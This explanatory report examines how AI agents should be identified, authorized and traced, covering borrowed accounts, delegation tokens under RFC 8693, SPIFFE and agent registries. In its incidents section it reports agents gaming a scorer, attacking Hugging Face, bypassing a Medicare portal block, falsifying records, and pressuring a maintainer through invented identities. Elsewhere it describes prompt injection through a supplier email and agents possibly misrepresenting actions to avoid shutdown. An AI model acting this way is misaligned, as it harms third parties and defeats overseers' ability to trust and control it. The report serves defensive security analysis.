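# Should AI agents have identities like people's? Attribution, accounts and controls for non-human actors

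## What does it mean for an agent to have an identity?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with limited human supervision. It acts through tools such as a mailbox, a web browser, a company's finance system or a command line. Each of these systems has to establish who or what is making a request before it opens a file or sends a payment. Engineers built most of them for people, who log in, and for programs that repeat a fixed task. An agent fits neither category, so organisations have improvised. Some let the agent use a person's login, while others give it an account meant for ordinary software or an identity of its own.

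Here, "identity" has a narrow technical meaning, the record a computer system uses to tell one caller from another and look up what that caller may do. The *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that many of these terms lack a single consistent definition. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses the word more ambitiously, for the continuing match between what an agent's makers declare it to be and what observers see it do. Checking that match would take constant observation, whereas a login page can check identity in the narrow sense in a second.

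### Passwords, tokens and scopes

Take Alice, who works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. Suppliers email her their invoices. She checks each one against the order, enters it in the finance system and submits it for payment. She would like an AI agent to do most of this.

Alice already has an *account*, an entry in the finance system that holds her name, settings and permissions. When she types her password, the system performs *authentication*. In the terms of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), this establishes that the "claimant" asking to come in is a "subscriber" already on record. *Authorization* determines what she may do once she is in. Suppose Alice may enter invoices and edit supplier records, but only her manager may release a payment above €10,000. Proving that she is Alice with her password does not change that limit.

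An institution can be much better at establishing who is behind an agent than at confirming what the agent is authorized to do. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar at which the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated governments' infrastructure for dealing with agents. She rated authenticating the person who approves an action "strong", establishing on whose behalf an agent acts "partial", and confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority "to be built".

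The quickest way for Alice to give her agent access is to share her password. People began doing this with ordinary apps years ago, and a draft standard from the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards) describes the problems it causes. The owner cannot revoke one app's access without changing the password, which cuts off all the other apps too. A break-in at any one app exposes the password and everything it protects.

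*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) finalized OAuth 2.0, a remedy that replaces the shared password with a *token*, a usually short-lived digital pass that identifies the caller to a system and specifies what the caller may do. In an example from a later IETF draft, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service a token for the photographs, so the service never sees her password.

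The *scope* of a token is the set of operations and data that it permits. Alice's agent might hold a token that, for the next hour, lets it read the invoice mailbox and create draft entries in the finance system. If the agent tries to edit a supplier's record, the system will reject the change, even though Alice could make it herself. Hardt's framework also lets an application obtain access on its own behalf rather than a user's. An agent may need both kinds of access, one for Alice's mailbox and another for a ledger that belongs to no particular user.

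In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever presents it, much as a train ticket does. So does an API key, a long-lived string that one program uses to call another, and it typically gives access to the whole service. People leave both in configuration files and logs. A valid credential therefore shows that the caller holds it, but this is evidence of who the caller is only if the credential has been managed well.

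### Four arrangements for Alice's agent

Suppose at 10:42 one morning the agent reads an email that appears to come from a paper supplier and contains a request to update the supplier's bank details. The agent makes the change, and the next payment goes to a stranger. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. A week later an auditor opens the finance system's log.

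If Alice gave the agent her own login, the entry reads "Alice changed the supplier's bank details". This is a borrowed account, and the agent's use of it is impersonation because only Alice's identity is visible. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary on US government systems, gives three possible explanations for such an entry: the employee made the change herself, the agent made it at her request, or the agent took a route that nobody expected. Alice may not know which is true. This situation can also arise without a deliberate handover. NIST finds the same two problems, impersonation and overly broad access, in the common practice of running an agent on one's own computer under one's own user account.

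An agent that borrows Alice's account can do everything she is permitted to do. It can read her correspondence with the personnel department and, if she has the authority, approve a colleague's expenses, though neither has anything to do with invoices. Borrowing an account does have the advantage of needing no setup. An article in The Hacker News, contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, also rates personal agents of this sort the easiest to govern, because each has one obvious owner and loses access when the owner does. That holds only if the investigator knows that an agent was involved, which the log does not record.

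With a shared service account, the entry instead reads "svc-finance changed the supplier's bank details". A service account is an account for software that performs a fixed job, and it is often shared and long-lived. If the nightly backup and a reporting tool use the same one, the auditor can guess that a program made the change, but cannot tell which program or for whom. An agent using the account can do whatever the account allows, which can be a great deal. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team puts on an existing account with broad powers. Within two weeks it has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details in a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Each step needs only permissions that the account already had.

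Sharing one agent among several people creates a further difficulty. The Hacker News article describes users who cannot access certain data themselves but can ask an agent that can. The system's rules permit every access, so no alarm goes off. If Alice is not allowed to change bank details but svc-finance is, she can change them through the agent, even though nobody decided to give her that power.

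The company can give the agent its own identity, recorded as non-human and linked to a responsible party, the person or organisation that answers for it. The log entry might now read "invoice-agent-07 changed the supplier's bank details, acting for Alice". This is delegation, which means acting for someone under one's own name, so that both identities are visible. The company chooses the agent's permissions separately from Alice's. If it had allowed the agent only to draft entries, the change would have failed and the log would show a refused attempt. If it had also allowed the agent to edit supplier records, the money would still have gone astray, but the log would show that the agent made the change on Alice's behalf.

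NIST favours this arrangement. Fisher and Galluzzo write that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. In October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. (NIST's newer pages say "SI agents" because a September 2026 executive order had federal agencies replace "AI" with "super intelligence".) NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every tenet. Basic design choices were still open in February, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public what information an agent's identity must contain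 and whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task.

The last arrangement is the user-like account, which an agent holds but systems treat largely as a human user's. The invoice agent appears in the staff directory, perhaps as "Ivo (invoice agent)", with a mailbox and a place in the accounts group. Suppliers can write to it and colleagues can message it. The log records "Ivo changed the supplier's bank details". Ivo has the accounts group's permissions, which are roughly the same as Alice's. Microsoft offers accounts of this kind for agents.

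In *What Kind of Identity Should Your AI Agent Have?*, first published by the identity vendor Aembit, Davé (2025) explains that giving an agent a username is appealing because it fits the login systems and working habits a company already has for its staff. He raises two worries. Employers grant people broad permissions partly because they count on human judgement, and an agent may use every permission it finds in pursuit of its goal. Investigators may also be unable to tell the agent's actions from a person's. How far the second worry applies to Ivo depends on whether the directory marks it as an agent and names someone who answers for it, so that the auditor knows whom to ask. If the directory lists only a plausible first name and surname, she will search for a human employee by that name.

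There is little firm data on how organisations choose among these arrangements. Otsuka and colleagues cite another source's figures, in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials inherited from people. The figures do not distinguish agent identities from user-like accounts, so they cannot be used to estimate how many agents are in staff directories.

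### Attribution and human treatment

These cases raise two questions. The first is about attribution, or whether the auditor can establish which agent took the action, on whose authority, and which person or organisation answers for it. The second is whether the agent gets human treatment, meaning the permissions, trust and safeguards designed for people. Permissions concern whether the agent has the access a person in that job would have. Trust concerns how others treat the agent, for instance whether the finance system and the staff handle its requests as they would a colleague's. Safeguards are the checks an employer relies on with staff, such as a periodic review of who has access to what.

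The table sorts the four arrangements by the two questions. It is this report's own arrangement and not a standard classification.

| | Actions attributable to the agent and a responsible party | Actions not attributable |
|---|---|---|
| **Human treatment** | User-like account | Borrowed account |
| **No human treatment** | Agent identity | Shared service account |

Each cell describes the typical case. A service account that only one agent uses, with a named owner on file, comes close to an agent identity, whatever the company calls it. An agent identity whose owner left last year and was never replaced has lost half of its attribution, the link to a current owner. The rows can also overlap. The service account in Bradshaw's story had sweeping powers, but they were the kind given to a program, and nobody had mistaken it for a member of staff. A company could also give an agent a mailbox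 but withhold the usual permissions.

One agent can fall into two cells of the table at once. Davé describes a health-care agent that opens patient records with permissions delegated by a clinician, but handles scheduling and billing with its own non-human credentials. Alice's agent might read her mail through her logged-in session and write to the ledger as invoice-agent-07. The table therefore classifies an agent's arrangement with one system, and an investigator may have to piece together several of these arrangements.

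The two questions need different arguments. The need to know who changed the bank details is a reason to move from the right-hand column to the left, and it supports an agent identity and a user-like account equally. If suppliers should be able to write to the agent as they write to Alice, that is a reason to choose the top row, but it does not help anyone trace what the agent did. The objection that software does not belong in the staff directory applies to the user-like account, not to the agent identity.

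### Identity without personhood

A technical identity implies neither legal personhood nor moral standing. The printing service in the OAuth example has its own credentials, but nobody concludes that it can own property or that switching it off would be wrong. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 of them for each human identity. Comparing agents with people, they describe an agent as having no legal personhood and an identity derived from a human or an organisation. An entry in a directory is not evidence for or against the view that an agent could have interests that matter morally.

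A passport refers to one lasting body, but an agent's identity might also refer to several different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, which many deployments may share; the configured agent, with its instructions and tools, which its operator can edit at any time; and the particular running process, of which there may be thousands at once. A person may also have granted authority to any of these. "Invoice-agent-07" most naturally names the configured agent. If the company replaces the underlying model in March, the log continues under the same name, and an auditor can find out which model changed the bank details in February only if someone recorded the model separately.

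## Why do safeguards designed for people fit agents badly?

An employer that gives Alice access to the finance system relies on both the system's rules and unwritten assumptions about her. She works at a human pace, in one place, and her job stays the same for months. She thinks twice before doing something foolish, wants to keep her job, and knows that an email from a supplier is not an order from her manager. Many access controls work only because these things are true of most staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

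### Pace, place and role

Some safeguards work because people are slow enough for others to catch their mistakes. If Alice processes sixty invoices a day and starts making a mistake at ten in the morning, a colleague or supplier has a fair chance of noticing before it spreads, and a supervisor who samples her entries every Friday sees a useful share of the week's work. An agent could make the same mistake in all sixty invoices within minutes. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the attorney Everett Lupton says that nobody can keep track of every action when an advanced agent makes many decisions in a short time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives the example of programmers reading each other's code before it goes live, which becomes a bottleneck when agents write code faster than people can read it. Rate limits can slow an agent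 down, but asking a person to approve every step soon leads to approval fatigue.

Unusual-login alerts assume that a user is in one place at a time. If Alice signs in from Dublin at nine and from Singapore at half past nine, the system raises an alarm because she cannot have made the trip. An agent has no single location, because its simultaneous processes can be spread over several data centres. An alert tuned to people will go off constantly during the agent's legitimate work unless an administrator exempts the agent, in which case its logins will never trigger the alert.

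The alert also misses an attack that agents are especially prone to. The fraudulent email about the paper supplier's bank details reached Alice's agent during a normal session. The credentials were valid and the agent was running where it always runs, so there was no unusual login to detect.

The rule that two people must approve a large payment also assumes that a different person is behind each account. Alice's manager can catch her mistake because the manager reads the invoice independently, but two agents that run on the same model may misread it in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* concludes that having one agent act and another review the action offers a weaker guarantee than using two people.

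A periodic access review depends on roles changing slowly. Every few months, a manager checks a list of who can do what and removes permissions that people no longer need. Between reviews, the personnel department reports who has joined, moved or left. Agents may go through no such process, and a review will miss any agent that is created and deleted before it takes place. PCQuest, drawing on an interview with Pankit Desai of the security vendor Sequretek, describes developers who can create an agent inside a business application in under a minute, then change or delete it without involving the central identity system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that software increasingly launches short-lived agents for single tasks, and that lasting credentials are unworkable for them.

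Longer-lived agents cause a different problem. Most companies assign permissions by role, so everyone in the accounts group can do what accounts staff do. This depends on someone knowing in advance which tasks the role involves. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent instead discovers what access it needs as it works, and it may split its task among subordinate agents that run in parallel. Companies may be tempted to grant all the access the agent might need at the start. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud systems and payments at the same time.

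The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access and starts approving payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. A quarterly or yearly review might eventually have trimmed the agent's permissions, but the attacker can act between reviews.

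### Judgement, discipline and instructions

As Davé noted, broad permissions depend on trust in human judgement. Alice may be able to open every supplier's file, but she would not download all of them to answer a question about one invoice. PCQuest observes that an employee may recognise that a permitted action is outside the job, but that we cannot assume an agent will. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that an agent with legitimate access can still, for example, retrieve information it does not need or share data with an unsuitable outside tool.

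In another of the Directorate's hypothetical cases, an agent installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A human technician might also have complied, but there is a good chance they would have asked why anyone wanted the logs gone.

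A milder version of this happened at a gym, according to an ABC News report cited in an August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An AI assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted time frame. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

Dismissal is the safeguard of last resort for staff, and much of its value comes from people trying to avoid it. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose. Its operator can shut it down to prevent further harm, but the prospect of shutdown may not make it behave better beforehand. It might even make the agent behave worse. The Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Discipline can still influence the people who deploy the agent, so it matters a good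 deal who is liable for what it does.

The last assumption is that the account holder can tell a document from an order. Alice knows that a supplier can ask for a change of bank details without being entitled to one, and security training teaches her to phone the supplier on a number she already has. An AI model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and prompt injection exploits the lack of a firm boundary between them. A partial remedy is to have the agent accept instructions only from inside the company. But an invoice mailbox is meant to accept outside requests, and PCQuest notes that the remedy helps less in such workflows because the source of a request does not establish whether it is legitimate.

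### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant the agents to work in isolation from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents began to communicate anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

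Ordinary supervision would have been too slow, since more than 50 agents joined the attack within a few hours of the first message. Their written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining anyway. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their runs early for this purpose. Disciplining individual agents seems unlikely to help in such a case.

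The agents did respond to one expected penalty. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. This belief led them to research extensively how to falsify the record, rather than to show the restraint most employers would hope for.

Agents can also treat messages from other agents as orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which left them open to manipulation.

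All this is weak evidence about an agent that does routine work such as filing invoices. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents were also under unusual pressure. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and some of these were impossible. METR's data was also missing some communication, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

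In the second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending consulted a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Australian ministers described the impact as relatively minor.

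A human researcher who is refused access usually gives up or applies for it, partly because breaking in is a crime. This agent did neither and got in without an account or password, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so login checks could not stop it. The portal's operator did not notice the intrusion either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

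The agent was again an internal one, without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI found the episode while searching the records of billions of evaluation and training runs. It has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things that nobody intended. An employer cannot work out from a count of incidents found in such a search how often its own agents will misbehave.

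The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a figure closer to a rate. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The tactic again relies on the assumption of one person per account, since someone who sees several accounts support a change will naturally suppose that several people support it.

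Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this figure is not a reliable estimate for office agents. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour, given the agents open access to the internet, and not told them to avoid deceiving people online. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent observations. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

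Each of the three incidents involved models with some of their usual safeguards missing, and two happened in tests of hacking ability. They show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they would with normal filters, narrow permissions and a task they can complete. Evidence from ordinary use is scarce. The gym booking is one case, and IT Brief New Zealand reports another from a limited, monitored rollout inside OpenAI. There, a model kept looking for ways past restrictions where earlier systems had tended to stop. OpenAI withdrew access and later restored it on a restricted basis, with new tests and a partly rebuilt monitoring system. Both cases suggest that the problem is not confined to hacking tests, but two anecdotes are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

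### People fail too

Someone who favours user-like accounts can reply that people are a security risk too. They fall for fraudulent emails, send files to the wrong address and keep access from jobs they left years ago. Information Age's *Software dev accidentally leaks Australian govt documents* reports that human error caused 37% of the data breaches notified in Australia between January and June 2025, up from 29% in the previous period. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches alongside the Medicare case. In 2022 an intruder used a "compromised user credential" at the retailer MyDeal and exposed the contact details of about 2.2 million customers. An attack on the prescription service MediSecure, disclosed in 2024, affected around 12.9 million people.

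The agency responsible for the Medicare portal had many privacy incidents before any agent was involved. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, which covers a national auditor's report, puts the number at 11,413 in 2024–25, up from 3,646 in 2020–21. Malicious actors caused much of the increase. A few file names and some aggregate statistics are minor by comparison.

I think this reply is right that an account held by a person is not a safe baseline. But these figures cannot show that agents are safer. Many people have held accounts for decades, so a fair comparison would need failures per task for both groups. It is also odd to argue that a safeguard is good enough for agents because it often fails with the people it was designed for.

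The reply is stronger against the idea that agents need an entirely separate kind of security. The Directorate itself advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. It especially emphasises least privilege, the old principle that users should have only the access their work requires. Scott Cadzow, who chairs a committee on securing AI at the European standards body ETSI, also told Live Science that the security challenge is not new.

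Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare AI agents with brokers and estate agents. Clients have always had to cope with representatives who may lack information or fail to do what the client wants. Komaitis and Chowdhury expect the same difficulty with AI agents on a much larger scale. The scale matters partly because copies of an agent share its faults. If Alice misunderstands a rule about tax on imported paper, she gets the invoices on her desk wrong, whereas every running copy of the company's agent may make the same mistake on the same morning.

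### Controls that are easier with agents

Some controls are also much easier to apply to agents than to people. Recording everything Alice does at work would be intrusive, and nobody can record what she is thinking. But a company can record everything an agent does, along with the reasoning the model writes out as it works. METR's investigators could tell from about 1,300 such transcripts that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

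The transcripts were not wholly reliable. In roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, an agent had falsified something on a small scale. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that oversight should therefore rely on sources the agent cannot modify rather than on its own reports. In Alice's company, this would mean comparing the agent's transcript with the finance system's log. The transcript also contains any mail the agent read, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the mailbox.

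A person or a program also has to read the records. The Medicare intrusion took place in June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it only by 12 August. According to Information Age, the company later said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review in which its AI models help search about 50 petabytes of data.

Narrow tasks are easier to monitor. PCQuest suggests checking whether an agent's actions still follow the expected sequence. Alice's agent should read an invoice, compare it with the order and draft an entry. If it starts creating user accounts, something is wrong, even if its permissions allow it. Alice herself often departs from routine for innocent reasons, so a system that questioned her each time would be useless and unpleasant.

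Agents are also easier to suspend than people. An employer needs a reason and some sort of procedure to suspend Alice, and a false accusation could damage her reputation. None of this applies to an agent, so an operator can stop it on slight suspicion. Guidance published in July by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends live monitoring, alerts for abnormal behaviour and a means of halting agents. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Operators can't stop an agent until they detect a problem, which is why OpenAI calls for safeguards that operate at the speed of the agents.

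The choice of account also affects suspension. If the agent borrows Alice's login, blocking the account locks her out. If it uses svc-finance, blocking that account may stop the nightly backup. If it has its own account, invoice-agent-07, the company can suspend it without interrupting anyone else, though it also has to cancel any tokens the agent still holds.

An employer can also test an agent more times than any job applicant would tolerate. AISI could run its exercise 122 times, and Alice's company could send its agent a hundred versions of the fraudulent supplier email before giving it access to real payments, then repeat the test whenever the company changes the underlying model. Good results would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when being evaluated.

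Finally, a company can give an agent permission for a single task. Alice would get little done if she had to request access to each invoice and lost it when she finished, but software can make such requests all day. The agent might receive a token that expires after ten minutes and lets it read one invoice and the matching order and create one draft entry. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that the system should check permissions at each request because, if it checks them only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Temporary credentials also suit agents that exist only briefly.

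According to PCQuest, it is hard to define precisely what access a single task needs, so companies often grant more than necessary. Some tasks also require a dangerous permission. If the agent's job is to update the paper supplier's record, a token limited to that record will protect every other supplier from the fraudulent email, but the agent can still change the paper supplier's bank details.

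## How can an action be traced to an agent and to the person behind it?

A company needs records that connect an action to both the agent and the person behind it, so that it can suspend the right agent or ask the right person what the agent was supposed to be doing. For example, at 10:40 Alice tells invoice-agent-07 to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice, number 4471, for €1,840. At 10:42 the finance system makes the payment and adds a line to its log. Whether that line mentions the agent depends on what happens between Alice's instruction and the payment.

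### From instruction to log entry

Alice has already logged in, so her session holds a token from the company's login server. The agent has its own credential. It asks the login server for a new token that the finance system will accept, and attaches that token to its payment request. The finance system checks that the login server signed the token, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers the payment. Then it pays and writes the log entry.

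Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another in this way. Their document is an IETF standard, also known as RFC 8693, and it allows two outcomes. In the first, the new token contains only Alice's name:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "pay-invoice-4471"
}
```

The "sub" entry identifies the subject, the person whose authority the request relies on, and "aud" identifies the audience, the system that should accept the token. A real token also includes the issuer and an expiry time.

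This is an impersonation token. For any action it covers, the finance system cannot distinguish the agent from Alice, so the log will read "Alice paid invoice 4471". The token can still be narrow. This one permits a single payment, and the login server could make it expire after a minute or work only once. That makes it much safer than giving the agent Alice's password, but the auditor learns no more from the log than if the agent had used her password.

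The second kind of token adds an "act" entry for the actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "pay-invoice-4471"
}
```

This is a delegation token. The log can now read "invoice-agent-07 paid invoice 4471, acting for Alice".

To get a token that names both Alice and itself, the agent has to send the login server two tokens, Alice's and its own. Alice's token may include a "may_act" entry that lists invoice-agent-07 as permitted to act for her, which lets the server turn other agents away. Even then, the standard leaves it to the server's policy whether the new token contains both names, so a company that wants delegation has to configure its login server to provide it.

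*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. A delegation token includes the agent's name, but the finance system must also record it. When an agent makes a payment for Alice, an older system may read only the token's "sub" entry, which names her, and record the payment as hers.

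For older systems, South proposes a gateway that reads the full token and passes on whatever simple key the old system accepts. The agent's name may then appear only in the gateway's log, so the company should keep that log for as long as it keeps the finance system's log. An agent that clicks through web pages in Alice's browser bypasses the token exchange, which is one reason some people propose that agents sign their web requests.

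The "act" entry also does not show whether the actor is an AI agent. In one of the standard's examples, the actor is an administrator acting for a user. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, notes that existing specifications provide no consistent way to classify actors. An auditor can tell that invoice-agent-07 is software only from its name.

The format also doesn't suit an agent that takes instructions from several people. If Alice and a colleague with different permissions both direct the agent in a group chat, it is unclear whose name belongs in "sub". South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

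### Adding a second agent

Suppose invoice-agent-07 checks the invoice against the order but leaves the transfer to payment-agent-02, which deals with the bank. The payment agent receives a token from the invoice agent and exchanges it for one that the company's bank gateway accepts:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent-02",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" }
  },
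  "aud": "bank-gateway",
  "scope": "pay-invoice-4471"
}
```

The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, and the entry nested inside it identifies the agent that acted just before. Each additional agent would add another level, with the first agent in the chain innermost.

The permissions should shrink along the way:

| Who | What they may do on Alice's authority |
|---|---|
| Alice | Read the invoice mailbox, enter invoices, edit supplier records, pay invoices up to €10,000 |
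| invoice-agent-07 | Read invoice 4471 and the matching order, pay that invoice |
| payment-agent-02 | Pay €1,840 for invoice 4471 to the account on file |

For Otsuka and colleagues, the defining constraint on delegation is that each handoff must narrow the set of permitted actions. Under this constraint, if a hidden instruction in the invoice causes payment-agent-02 to try to edit a supplier's record, the attempt fails. In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues suggest a restricted scope as a protection against abuse but do not require it. A badly configured login server could therefore give payment-agent-02 all of Alice's permissions, and the token would still comply with the standard.

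Strict narrowing also has a drawback. An agent cannot pass on a permission it lacks, so invoice-agent-07, which reads email from strangers, must have permission to pay the invoice even though it never makes payments itself. The company could instead give payment-agent-02 a standing permission to pay whatever other agents ask it to, but then anyone who can reach that agent could use its powers, as with svc-finance. Limiting invoice-agent-07's permission to one invoice and one amount keeps the risk of the stricter design small.

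South describes two ways to produce the narrower tokens. An agent can return to the login server at every handoff, which lets the company enforce one policy centrally but adds a delay each time. Or it can use token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits to add restrictions to its own token without contacting a server. This is faster and suits agents that share no login server, but if Alice withdraws her permission, there is no obvious way to notify everyone who holds a restricted copy.

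Cancellation can fail with a central server too. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token for a new one does not tie the new token to the old one. If Alice spots a mistake at 10:41 and cancels the invoice agent's token, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires. The company can build a way to pass the cancellation on, and South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID protocol for notifying other systems of security events. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. Limiting a token to one payment, for example, reduces the damage it can do if the cancellation arrives late.

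Under RFC 8693, the bank gateway must consider only the token's top-level entries and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the payment. Earlier actors, whose names are nested inside the token, are "informational only". Suppose the security team discovers at 10:41 that a fraudulent email has misled invoice-agent-07. If the gateway receives a token that names this agent as an earlier actor, it must not refuse the payment for that reason. The company has to intervene elsewhere, for instance by having the login server stop issuing tokens for chains that include the agent.

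The inner names are therefore mainly useful to the auditor, who has to trust the servers that wrote them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested names but has no common rules for adding, preserving or checking them, so one server might keep the whole chain while another might keep only the latest actor.

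Their proposal gives each workflow a fixed identifier and lets a company choose whether recipients receive the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. A recipient that gets the earlier names could also use them in access decisions. In the stronger versions, each agent signs proof of its own step, so the auditor does not have to trust the server. The proposal is a draft by four engineers at different companies, not an adopted standard. If invoice-agent-07 starts three helpers at once, each branch has its own token, and the auditor still has to piece them together.

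### Which process, and whose agent

All these tokens identify the right agent only if the program using the name invoice-agent-07 really is invoice-agent-07. If its credential is a long-lived key in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can use the name.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids such keys. When the agent's process starts, a companion system called SPIRE checks the process's properties before issuing an identity document. The agent uses this document to prove its identity to the login server, which can prove its own in return. The document soon expires and SPIRE replaces it automatically, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. SPIFFE also distinguishes between running copies of an agent, even if we count them as one agent, so the log can record which copy paid the invoice.

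The method has two weaknesses. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the content". It can establish that an approved process is making the request, but not what the process will do next. It also depends on control of the machines. The paper supplier cannot inspect the servers at Alice's company, so it has no independent reason to trust an identity they issue.

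Neither SPIFFE nor the delegation token identifies the person responsible for the agent. Alice's name is in the token because she asked for the payment, but she may not have chosen the model or decided what the agent can access. The company needs a registry that lists each agent with its purpose, permissions and current owner, who might be the head of accounts.

Companies already have software that creates and removes staff accounts when people join or leave, often through a standard called SCIM. South describes an experimental extension that would give agents their own type of SCIM record, with owners and group memberships. Some tools instead let any program register itself and receive an identifier automatically. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, took this approach to make connections easy. South warns that self-registration creates large numbers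 of anonymous callers with no link to a developer or organisation.

The registry matters most when nobody instructs the agent. If the agent runs every night and pays whatever bills are due, it acts on its own behalf, which under RFC 8693 is neither delegation nor impersonation. Its token does not contain Alice's identity, so the owner listed in the registry is the only link to a person.

An agent can also keep running after its owner leaves the company. A commentary in SC Media recommends asking whether a departing employee created any agents, whether those agents are still running and whether they should be. Shutting them all down might stop a process the company depends on, but ignoring them leaves working credentials that nobody is responsible for.

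When the company retires an agent, South advises removing its identity from every connected system, because cancelling only the current tokens leaves a registration that an attacker might revive. The company should still archive the registry entry and never reuse the name, or an auditor who finds "invoice-agent-07" in an old log may contact the owner of a different agent.

### What to keep after the agent has gone

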